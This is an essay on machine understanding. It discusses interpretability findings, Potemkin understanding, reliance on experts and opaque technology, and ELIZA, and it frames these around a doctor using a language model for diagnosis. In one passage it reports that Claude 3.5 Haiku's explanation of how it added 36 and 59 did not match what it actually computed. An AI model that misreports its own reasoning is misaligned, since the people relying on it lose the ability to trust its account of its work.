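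The result covers one network trained in one way. Vafa and colleagues mention earlier work by Lemos and others, who did recover Newton's law from a network trained on orbits, after redesigning the network for that purpose. Physicists have since used a network to help recover a force law in a plasma.

### Defining a concept and using it

The failure to write an ABAB rhyme is an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), who began by asking why exams work on people. An exam on haiku contains only a few of the possible questions, but the examiner still learns a lot from it because people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every example wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions expose the mistake.

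Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an *interpretation* of a concept as a rule that marks every possible example or definition as right or wrong, and they call the correct interpretation f*. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any person whose answers all agree with f* must hold f* itself. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it agrees with f* on the whole keystone but departs from it elsewhere, a name taken from the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. An exam designed for people is therefore a sound test of a model only if the model cannot go wrong in ways that people don't.

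To see whether models break this condition, they took a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and had seven models define each one. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to judge whether an example fitted the concept, write an example of their own, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. This is how often they failed on concepts they had defined correctly:

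| Model | Judging examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent in the first column. (Mancoridis and colleagues report double these figures, so that guessing scores 1.) Each model wrote only 32 examples, so the margins of error in the second column are wide and only the largest gaps between models mean much.

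Reciting a definition is weaker evidence of understanding than the argument needs. Teachers know students who can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but can't recognise a case of it. Turing called this learning something "parrot fashion". So people also make some of the kinds of mistakes shown in the table. But it is hard to think of a person who would give all three of GPT-4o's answers about rhyme. It explained correctly that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem rhyme. When it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

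All seven models came out in 2024 or early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so the percentages don't show how a current model would score. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, still made such errors. It was the best of the seven at judging examples but shared last place at editing them.

Queloz and Beckmann accept the findings but reject the name "Potemkin". A Potemkin village has nothing behind its fronts, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error, and failed only when it had to write the rhyme. They argue that nobody can tell from its answers alone whether it had no internal machinery for producing rhymes, had the machinery but didn't use it, or used it but something else inside the model overrode the result. The three answers are strange, but they don't show that the model completely lacked understanding.

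### Three grades of understanding

In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the same two philosophers, Beckmann and Queloz, proposed asking what kind of understanding a given mechanism inside a model could support, rather than whether models understand. They take understanding to mean seeing connections, and they distinguish three grades of it by what a model connects.

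*Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of one thing. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, and to photographs of it. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature therefore influences the model's output as well as responding to the bridge.

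*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of them as they change. The main example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Tracking the board is difficult because one move can flip many discs. Researchers trained a simple classifier for each of the 64 squares to tell from the network's internal activity whether the square was empty or held a disc belonging to the current player or the opponent. The classifiers were almost always right. When the researchers altered the activity so that a disc changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal only on the altered board.

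Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, with less flattering results. They trained networks on lists of moves and then, as they had with orbits, gave them new tasks that depend on the board. They scored how similarly a network treated two lists of moves that led to the same board, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the network uses no information about the board. A network of the type that chatbots use scored 0.70, and the same type of network with no training on Othello scored 0.71. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

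The two findings are compatible. A network trained to choose moves can keep a record of the board and use it for that purpose without using it when it has to learn something else. It is therefore not enough to ask whether a network has a model of the board; one also has to ask what the network uses the model for.

*Principled understanding*, the highest grade, replaces many separate facts with a rule that generates them. The best example is a very small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, where counting starts again from 0 on reaching 113, as a clock does at 12. So 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. The training penalised large weights, which favoured a compact method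 over a long list of memorised sums.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method. The network represents a number a by the angle 2πka/113 on a circle, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle grows. It combines the angles for a and b with formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and then gives every candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

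The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1. Wrapping round at 113 needs no extra step, because a full turn of the circle ends where it began.

One circle isn't precise enough. With k = 1 and a right answer of 13, the neighbouring numbers 12 and 14 score 0.998, which is hard to tell from the right answer's 1. With k = 2 they drop to 0.994, but 69 and 70 now score 0.998. Those two are on the opposite side of the first circle, where they score almost −1, so adding the scores from both circles rules them out. The network combines five circles, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

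Language models contain similar machinery. Queloz and Beckmann report a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, in which the same 28 neurons handle ordinary sums and calculations with months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February.

On this scale, the orbit network has a good record of where planets go but shows no sign of the principle that moves them. The scale assumes that understanding is seeing connections, and Searle would say that the small network rotates angles without knowing that they stand for numbers. Beckmann and Queloz also admit that a rule fixed during training is *crystallised* understanding, while finding a new rule on the spot would be *fluid* understanding. They cited the ARC-AGI puzzles in judging language models weak at the fluid kind. That judgement fits older models best. Models that reason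 at length before they answer, starting with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, have scored far higher on the first version of these puzzles than earlier language models.

### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model with a good method for a task seldom relies on that method alone. Researchers instead find what the two call *polyphony*, in which many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to an answer side by side and nothing inside the model controls them.

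One analogy compares a model to a jury that sits for several days, with new jurors each day. Each day's jurors stand for one layer of the model, and the notes they leave for the next day's jurors stand for the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. No juror sees the whole case, but the jury delivers one verdict at the end.

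The sum 36 + 59 fits this description, because two crude estimates combine to give an exact answer. Lindsey and colleagues found another kind of overlap when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One route went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the team replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But a second route, active at the same time, went directly from Dallas to Austin. In GPT-2, an older and smaller model, researchers searched twenty times for the part of the network that performs a given task. They found several parts with little in common, each of which could perform the task by itself.

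Sometimes a worse mechanism outweighs a better one. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that assesses an argument's validity from its logical form. The models were still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were absurd, because other mechanisms responded to its content.

If Queloz and Beckmann are right, a single success or failure by a model supports much weaker conclusions than the same result from a person.

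Researchers trained GPT-2 to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on actors' names, because some had appeared mostly in favourable reviews and others mostly in unfavourable ones. Swapping the name often reversed the classification.

Bad performance can also mislead, because a network may fail at a new task despite having the relevant knowledge. In 2024 Vafa and others trained a network on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but its predictions implied impossible streets, and it did badly when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it was very far from having recovered the city's street map. In 2026 Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague reported finding an accurate map inside the network. They attributed its failures on unusual journeys to the mechanism that marks the taxi's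 position on the map. This doesn't show that the orbit network learned Newton's law, which nobody has reported finding inside it.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a similar case from tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In one test, a bag of popcorn was labelled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that someone who found the bag would expect chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, the model often still said the person would expect chocolate. This seemed to prove that it had only memorised the test, but later researchers found that many such mistakes disappeared once the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag lets a person see. The model had made those mistakes because it failed to work out that the person could see the popcorn, rather than because it could not track beliefs.

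Queloz and Beckmann therefore separate the *depth* of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its best machinery for a subject is) from its *hold* (how reliably that machinery controls what the model does). Patchy results could come from shallow understanding with a firm hold or from deep understanding with a weak one. A model that lacks the machinery needs more basic training, while one that has it may only need further training in when to use it, or more room to work through the problem before it answers.

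Human brains also do many things at once, and people use shortcuts all the time. Queloz and Beckmann accept this objection but reply that people's abilities still go together well enough for the usual inferences to work. The difference between people and models is therefore one of degree, and it could shrink as models improve. Most of their evidence also comes from small or older models, since nobody can yet fully analyze the largest ones. It shows that such mixtures occur, but it is much less clear how often they determine a current model's answers.

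### Three camps and an argument against two of them

Queloz and Beckmann sort the debate about machine understanding into three camps. *Anthropomorphisers* freely apply words like "understand" to models. They place Piantadosi and Hill here, along with Mandelkern and Linzen. *Deflationists*, such as Noam Chomsky, Gary Marcus and Emily Bender, think such words are inappropriate and prefer to talk about statistics and pattern-matching. *Indifferentists* think the question doesn't matter as long as the outputs are good. Queloz and Beckmann say people more often act on this view than defend it in print.

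Their case against the anthropomorphisers is polyphony. The ordinary concept carries the expectation that someone who can explain a thing can also do it, and for models that expectation fails. Against the other two camps they use what they call the *reintroduction argument*:

1. People who use a model have to tell outputs that deserve trust from outputs that don't.
2. A purely mathematical description of the model can't do this, since it fits good and bad answers equally well.
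3. "Pattern-matching" can't do it either, because some pattern-matching deserves trust and some doesn't. One has to say which.
4. The kind that deserves trust is the kind that follows the real dependencies in the subject, holds up in new cases, or fits together with what else is true of it.
5. These are the very things that philosophers have offered as accounts of understanding. So whoever draws the distinction is using the concept, even if they avoid the word.

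The argument works well against a deflationist who says only that everything a model does is "just" pattern-matching. Tracing the preeclampsia answer was worth doing because there were two kinds of pattern-matching to tell apart. A network trained only to give the right remainder ended up doing trigonometry, so the argument also works against inferring simple machinery from simple training, an inference Keller and Eisenmann reject too.

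Step 5 is less secure. A good thermometer follows temperature, while a bad one is thrown off by damp air. We tell them apart by asking what each one responds to, but nobody thinks this shows that the good thermometer understands the weather. So following a real dependency can't be enough for understanding. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that a thermometer follows one quantity, while a diagnosis depends on a whole web of causes and symptoms, and that the concept of understanding returns only when there is such a web. That answer is reasonable, but it means the concept returns by degrees, and a deflationist may say that making a thermometer more complicated doesn't make it understand anything.

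### Could wide testing do the sorting instead?

A more serious objection from an indifferentist is that enough testing might separate good outputs from bad ones without anyone asking what the model understands. A hospital could run the model on many past cases and record how often it was right for each sort of patient. Suppose it made no mistake in n cases. If its true error rate were p, the chance of such a run would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. After 3,000 cases without a mistake, the hospital could be fairly confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. The calculation does not involve what goes on inside the model. Even Mancoridis and colleagues grant that a model that scores 95 per cent on a random sample of exam questions can be expected to score 95 per cent on another sample, however little it understands.

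Queloz and Beckmann's objection about which past cases count as similar is strong mainly when the records contain only two or three patients with the same combination of findings. Otherwise the doctor can group cases by what she can see, without a diagnosis. For example, she can look up how often the model was right about women in the last third of pregnancy with high blood pressure and pain under the ribs.

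The hospital could also test the model on varied cases by rewording them, adding irrelevant details, or changing one finding that ought to change the diagnosis. Queloz and Beckmann recommend such tests when nobody can inspect the model's internal workings, though they think the results give hints rather than proof. They would add that a tester who requires answers to stay the same when a case is reworded, and to change when the disease changes, is requiring what Hills and de Regt call understanding. The indifferentist can accept that description without changing position. If "understanding" means passing these tests, it is another word for reliability over a wide range of cases, and the hospital could test for that reliability without using the word.

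The hospital needs testers who understand the disease. Somebody has to know that the week of pregnancy should affect the diagnosis and that the colour of the patient's coat shouldn't. The argument does show that it is hard to design good tests without the concept of understanding, but the understanding those tests rely on is the testers'. Whether the model understands the disease remains an open question.

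Testers also overlook things. A team checking the film-review model might have varied the length, style and spelling of the reviews for months without thinking to change the actors' names. Once researchers had looked inside the model and seen that it was using the names, changing them was an obvious test that needed no special equipment. Helping testers decide what to vary may be the most practical use of looking inside a model at present. It can seldom replace their tests, because a trace shows how the model reached only one answer. The doctor would need another trace for the next patient, and the method gives satisfying insight only about one time in four.

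## The television and reliance on what other people understand

The doctor can't explain how her language model reaches a diagnosis. She probably can't explain how her television works either, but nobody thinks that's a reason to stop watching it. The comparison suggests that relying on a neural network is nothing new, and people made similar comparisons before television existed.

In *Science as a Vocation*, a lecture first given in Munich in 1917, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) asked whether science had given people a better knowledge of the conditions they live under. He thought it hardly had. A streetcar passenger who isn't a physicist has no idea what sets the car in motion, and he doesn't need to know, because he can count on the car and plan his day around it. Weber said that people in societies without machines know incomparably more about their tools. He also bet that even the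 economists in the audience would each explain differently why money buys things, and why it sometimes buys more and sometimes less.

Weber thought modern people are distinguished by their belief, about such things, that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time". They believe that no mysterious forces move the streetcar and that people can in principle master everything by calculation. Weber called this the disenchantment of the world. The belief is true of the streetcar, since the passenger could ask an engineer or read a book about electric motors. It is shakier for money, which people already relied on every day in 1917, because Weber's economists would have given several different answers.

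Weber treated learning how a thing works as much the same as mastering it by calculation. For a neural network, the two are different. Anyone with the weights and enough time could calculate every output, so the network contains no mysterious forces, but wanting to know how it arrives at a diagnosis is not enough to find out.

Lem described the same change in *Summa Technologiae*. People once knew both what their tools did and how they worked, as with a hammer or a bow. In industrial society, some people operate machines, others use them, and others understand their design. Someone watching television, in Lem's example, is only a user. Nobody understands the design of every device, but Lem thought that society as a whole does, because its members' partial knowledge adds up to complete knowledge.

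Lem didn't think this would hold for all future machines. He expected cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things, to produce devices whose structure nobody would understand. An engineer designs a bridge on paper before building it. What Lem called a *black box* is built without such a design, and its builders only make sure that the right outputs follow from the inputs. He was confident that such devices were possible because we are examples of them. We can jump without being able to write down what our nerves and muscles do, and nature produced us without a blueprint.

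Lem thought nobody would know how a black box worked, mainly because nobody would need to. Neural networks only partly fit his prediction. Engineers design the training procedure rather than the finished mechanism, but many people now want to know how the mechanism works and have found it hard to find out.

### From the camera to the screen

Suppose the doctor watches the news on a digital television. A studio camera divides each picture into about two million dots and records the colour of each dot as numbers. At 25 pictures a second, this makes about 1.2 billion bits a second, roughly a hundred times what the broadcaster sends. An encoder therefore keeps mainly the changes from one picture to the next and leaves out detail that the eye would miss. Another device adds extra bits that let the receiver repair errors, and a transmitter sends the result as radio waves. The doctor's aerial turns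 the waves into a tiny varying voltage, the tuner selects a channel, and a chip recovers the bits, repairs them and rebuilds the pictures. In a liquid-crystal screen, other voltages control how much red, green and blue light gets through at each dot. Radio engineers understand the transmitter and the tuner, coding theorists the error repair, video compression specialists the encoder, and physicists and chemists the liquid crystals.

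Adding up what specialists know, as Lem does, amounts to understanding a television only if somebody also knows how the parts fit together. Written standards provide much of this knowledge by specifying exactly what passes from one stage to the next. A compression engineer doesn't need to know how liquid crystals behave, but does need to know the data format the decoder requires. If the standards vanished and the engineers stopped talking to one another, society would no longer understand television in Lem's sense, even though each engineer would know as much as before.

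### How much people think they know

People easily overlook their dependence on specialists, because they think they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002, in a series of experiments that began with 16 students at Yale. According to a later paper, *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they first taught participants to rate their own understanding on a 7-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, and each step had to cause the next. They also answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

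Participants rated their understanding of the devices lower after trying to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was much larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. One likely reason is that people notice at once when they can't name a capital, whereas someone who has used zips for years may feel sure of how they work until asked what the slider does to the teeth.

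Other researchers have since found the illusion in experts as well as novices. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, tested 48 children in each of three school years, starting with kindergarten. The older children also rated their understanding of devices lower after trying to explain them, but not their understanding of procedures.

The ratings may fall partly because people reinterpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Likewise, a participant who gives herself a 5 for can openers may mean that she is good at opening cans. In *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) similarly objected that people may first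 judge how well they know a device's function, and judge their knowledge of its mechanism only after explaining it. In that case, the drop in ratings would exaggerate how wrong people were about the mechanism.

Rebecca Lawson, in *The science of cycology* (2006), avoided this difficulty by testing what people knew about bicycles. She gave volunteers an unfinished sketch and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. She also asked them to pick the correct frame, pedals and chain from sets of four pictures, so that she could tell ignorance from poor drawing. She counted only errors that would have badly impaired the bicycle. For example, many people drew the chain around both wheels, which would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. The table shows how many people made at least one such error.

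| Who took the test | Number of people | Errors in drawing | Errors in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts whom Lawson told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle to look at | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The hint given to the group in the second row didn't help. Lawson attributes that group's higher error rate largely to its larger share of women, who in these two groups made about three times as many errors as men. Nearly all the volunteers who seldom or never cycled had once learned to ride. Those in the first row rated their knowledge of bicycles at 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 after it.

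Riding a bicycle evidently doesn't require knowing where the chain goes. The last row suggests why people can manage without remembering this, since most of them got the answer right once they could look. Looking is less help to the owner of a television. If she takes off the back she sees circuit boards, and to learn more she has to ask somebody who knows or read something that person wrote.

### Why it is reasonable to rely on experts

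*Folkscience* (Keil, 2003) answers this problem with what psychologists call the division of cognitive labour. People have only a rough framework for how the world works, and they supplement it by judging who knows more and relying on them. *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Keil, Stein and colleagues, 2008) found that even five-year-olds have some sense of which kinds of knowledge go together in other people's minds. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) suggests that scientists' own understanding may also have gaps, and that science succeeds because they have learned to use what others understand.

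That people rely on experts doesn't show that they are right to. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that they are in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His argument concerns a layperson, A, an expert, B, and a claim such as "smoking causes lung cancer":

1. B has good reasons to believe the claim.
2. A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe it.
3. So A has good reasons to believe the claim, even if A has none of B's evidence and couldn't follow it.

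One could object that A's reasons are about B, not about smoking. Hardwig accepted that A has no evidence for the claim in the ordinary sense, but he thought it would be irrational for A to ignore B and trust their own untrained judgement instead. If people could rationally believe only what they had checked for themselves, hardly anyone, including scientists, could rationally believe much. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in it.

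The second step is the hard one for a layperson, who has to pick the right expert without being able to judge the expert's work. Qualifications and a good record help, as does agreement among experts who have checked one another's work. In a later paper, Hardwig stressed that someone who relies on an expert must also trust the expert to be honest, because the expert could usually deceive them fairly easily.

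Reliance on experts also affects how much people think they understand. In 2016 the psychologists Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told people about invented discoveries, such as a rock that glows without any source of light. Some participants read that scientists fully understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists could not yet explain it. Neither group received an explanation, but participants rated their *own* understanding higher if they had read that scientists understood the phenomenon. The difference disappeared when participants read that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. People apparently treat knowledge they could get from others as partly their own, which is close to the belief Weber described.

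This could mislead people about AI. Someone who assumes engineers can explain a language model may feel they understand it a little themselves, although the engineers have no full explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) warns of a related mistake, in which people count whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system as something they already know.

The owner of a television can rely on more than an expert's word. If the set fails, she sees a frozen picture or a dark screen. Its makers have to follow published electrical safety standards, and independent laboratories can check that they have. A technician can trace a fault to one part and replace it. A 1985 European directive also gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, because they have to pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves they were negligent.

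### A television that nobody could explain

If a firm sold a television as good as any other, but nobody, including its makers, could explain how it worked, a buyer would hardly notice the difference. She could still see whether the picture was good and return the set if it wasn't. The maker would still be liable if the set caught fire, and a laboratory could still run a hundred sets at full brightness for months and measure how hot they got.

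The biggest problem would be repair, because a technician who didn't know what any part was for could only swap parts at random or replace the whole set. The laboratory would also struggle to predict how the set would behave in untested conditions, such as a damp kitchen or a power surge after a lightning strike. Engineers who know how an ordinary television works can tell which components a surge would reach first and add protection before anyone loses a set.

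The owner therefore relies less on other people's understanding than Lem's account suggests. She relies mainly on being able to see failures that do her little harm. The doctor with the language model has neither advantage, because a wrong diagnosis can harm her patient and looks as good on the screen as a right one. She may discover the mistake only when the patient gets worse, and perhaps not even then if the patient goes to another hospital. To get the feedback that a television owner gets at a glance, the hospital would have to follow up its patients and compare their outcomes with the model's suggestions.

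Hardwig's argument still applies to the doctor, but the expert's reasons are different. An engineer can explain why a bridge will stand, but an engineer who recommends the language model can say only that it was right about, for example, 95 per cent of the patients in a trial. That result is a good reason to rely on the model for similar patients, and doctors accept the same kind of evidence for drugs whose mechanism nobody knows. It is a weaker reason in cases unlike those tested, where an explanation would help to predict what the model will do.

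Lawmakers have begun to adapt liability law to products that are hard to explain. A 2024 European directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and will apply to products that come on to the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will be able to presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. An injured person could then win compensation even if nobody knows what went wrong inside the system. The rule gives developers a reason to be careful but no guidance on how to prevent the next failure.

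### Nobody understands a whole airliner either

Television may be too easy a comparison, since its failures are easy to see and do little harm. An airline passenger can't see a crack in the wing and may die if the wing fails, so she depends much more on what other people know. But a Boeing 747 has about six million parts, and no engineer could explain all of them. Someone might conclude that we already trust our lives to machines that nobody understands, and that neural networks are just another example.

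The fact that no single person understands all of a 747 doesn't mean that no group of people does. Somebody chose each part for a purpose and recorded the choice in drawings, calculations and maintenance manuals. Other engineers know how the parts interact, and anyone with the right training can investigate further.

The value of such knowledge is clearest after something goes wrong. The Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers, and in 1954 two of them broke up in the air. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights, until the cabin tore open. The metal had cracked at the corner of an opening in the cabin wall, where the stress was greater than the designers had believed. The investigators could find this serious gap in the designers' knowledge because they knew what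 the cabin wall was for, what forces acted on it and how metal behaves under repeated loads. Engineers could then correct the fault in later aircraft.

When knowledge of a machine is divided among many people, it doesn't always reach those who need it. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention it. People at Boeing knew what the software did, so Lem would have said that society understood the machine. But the pilots who had to deal with the software when the sensor failed did not know what it did. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators could still reconstruct the failure from the flight recorders and design documents, and Boeing changed the software so that it compares two sensors.

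A neural network's developers have a file with the exact value of every weight. But nobody decided what each weight was for, so the file has no labels like "cabin wall" on an aircraft drawing. Interpretability researchers are trying to add the labels afterwards. They have done this for the small network that adds numbers modulo 113, which a group of people can now understand much as they understand an aircraft. They have labelled only fragments of large language models. The airliner comparison is therefore wrong for today's large language models, but it could become right.

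### Other people are opaque too

A better comparison might be with people. When the doctor asks a colleague for a second opinion, neither of them knows what his nerve cells are doing. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, who works on mathematical genomics, make this comparison in an article for Warwick Business School. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and nobody can inspect them to see whether a piece of advice is sound. People manage well enough by asking one another for reasons, changing an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and pointing out contradictions with earlier statements. Chater and Myers recommend questioning AI systems in the same way, both before release and throughout their use.

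The comparison shows that we can't require an explanation of how something works internally before we rely on it, because then we could never take anyone's advice. It doesn't yet show that a neural network is like a colleague in the ways that make the colleague's advice worth taking.

One obvious difference concerns explanations. Lem observed that nobody could ask a black box that ran a steel mill about the social consequences of each decision and expect an answer. A language model will answer, but its answer may not describe what it did, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59. Chater and Myers accept this but reply that people do the same. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Four in ten chose the pair on the far right, and about one in eight chose the pair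 on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

So a colleague's account of his own thinking is not always reliable either, but the doctor can still use it. When he says he suspects preeclampsia because of the blood pressure and the liver enzymes, she can check whether those findings support the diagnosis, whatever really led him to it. She can do the same with the model's reasons. An explanation may misreport how someone reached a conclusion and still be a good argument for it, and the argument is what she needs to decide about the patient. But she can't safely infer from a good argument in this case that the model will reason well in the next one.

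A doctor can make that inference more safely about a colleague, because she knows the kinds of mistakes doctors make. They get tired, overlook rare diseases, and give too much weight to the last dramatic case they saw, and she does the same. Medical examinations depend on this familiarity too. Experience with human poets would not have prepared anyone for GPT-4o's mistakes with rhyme. But people who use a model every day can learn where it tends to go wrong, as they once had to learn about their colleagues.

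Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, treats such familiarity as the main basis for trust. He calls human beings "fundamentally opaque" and argues that trust has never required transparency. His model is the relationship between a dog and its handler, who can't explain what goes on in the dog's brain but knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. Wood observes that people often trust their own pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do.

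That example shows how people come to trust, but not that their trust is justified. An owner who is sure that her dog would never bite may be wrong, and the psychologist's caution may be better founded. Wood himself notes that owners aren't always good at predicting what their animals will do, and that some technical knowledge is necessary too. Familiarity justifies reliance only if the handler has had enough chances to find out when she was wrong. She can see at once when a dog ignores a command, but a doctor may see no sign that a model has missed a rare disease.

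People also answer for what they do. A colleague who gives careless advice may lose his reputation, his licence or a lawsuit, so he has a reason to take care and to admit when he is unsure. These penalties give a language model no such reason. Wood's comparison deals with part of this problem, because a handler is responsible for her dog even when she couldn't have predicted exactly what it would do. If the doctor is the model's handler, there is always somebody to hold responsible. But it would be unfair to blame her for an error she couldn't have detected, and blaming her wouldn't make the model more accurate. The developers who trained it and the hospital that bought it were better able to test it, so they should carry much of the responsibility.

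Unlike a dog, a model can change overnight. Developers regularly replace one version with another, often under nearly the same name, and the new version may be better on average but make mistakes that the old one never made. What the doctor has learned about when to doubt the model might then be out of date without her knowing it. The hospital would have to test the new version before she relied on it, including on the kinds of cases that the old version had always got right.

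## ELIZA, chatbots and reliance on what seems to understand

Unlike a television, a chatbot can seem to understand its user. It answers her questions in ordinary sentences, refers back to what she said earlier and gives reasons when she asks for them. We rely on other people partly because they seem to understand, so we may rely on a machine for the same reason, whether or not its answers are right. People have worried about this since the first chatbot, ELIZA, even though its author could explain the program completely.

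### How ELIZA answered

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at MIT. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to the computer, and the program typed a reply. Its best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns a client's remarks back into questions. If the user typed "It seems that you hate me", the program worked like this:

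1. It looked up each word in a list of keywords and found "you". If it found several keywords, it used the one that Weizenbaum had ranked highest.
2. It tried the patterns stored with "you". One was (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. This pattern split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. The reply rule stored with that pattern was (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU). The program put the third part, "hate", in place of the 3 and typed "What makes you think I hate you".

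The program contained no information about hatred. It would also have turned "It seems that you laminate me" into "What makes you think I laminate you". It dropped everything after the first full stop or comma that followed a keyword, so someone who typed "You upset me. My father died yesterday" could have got the reply "What makes you think I upset you".

If ELIZA found no keyword, it either made a remark that would fit almost anything or went back to something the user had said earlier. In the conversation that Weizenbaum published, a user who has complained about her boyfriend and her father types the single word "Bullies". ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The program returned to the boyfriend only because "Bullies" was not on its list of keywords, though the question looks like a therapist's insight. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025)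 confirms that the program could do this by running the original code, found in Weizenbaum's archives, and reproducing the published conversation almost exactly.

### What the users supplied

Weizenbaum chose psychotherapy because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without seeming stupid. If a client mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the client assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption about the program, crediting it with knowledge and insight that they had supplied themselves.

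Weizenbaum hoped that explaining the program would end the illusion, and that readers would think "I could have written that". It didn't always work. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine (Weizenbaum, 1967). Yet when she asked to try it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion. But people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them. She may simply not have wanted her employer to read what she typed.

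In 1967, Weizenbaum wrote that no test of understanding is completely reliable, even between people, and that we count someone as understanding us if they do so well enough for the purpose at hand. He did not conclude that machines can't understand. His tone later changed. According to lecture notes in the University of St Andrews' *Joseph Weizenbaum*, he was shocked that people wanted private conversations with a program as simple as ELIZA, that therapists suggested automated therapy, and that some people thought he had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Times Higher Education's *Deep Thought and delusions of grandeur* quotes his later remark that a very short exposure to the program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

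In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible but argued that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they will always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. This argument doesn't depend on how often a computer is right. It has little force against using a language model to suggest preeclampsia, which the patient either has or doesn't have. It has more force against letting the model decide whether to deliver her baby ten weeks early, because that decision requires weighing a danger to the mother against a danger to the child.

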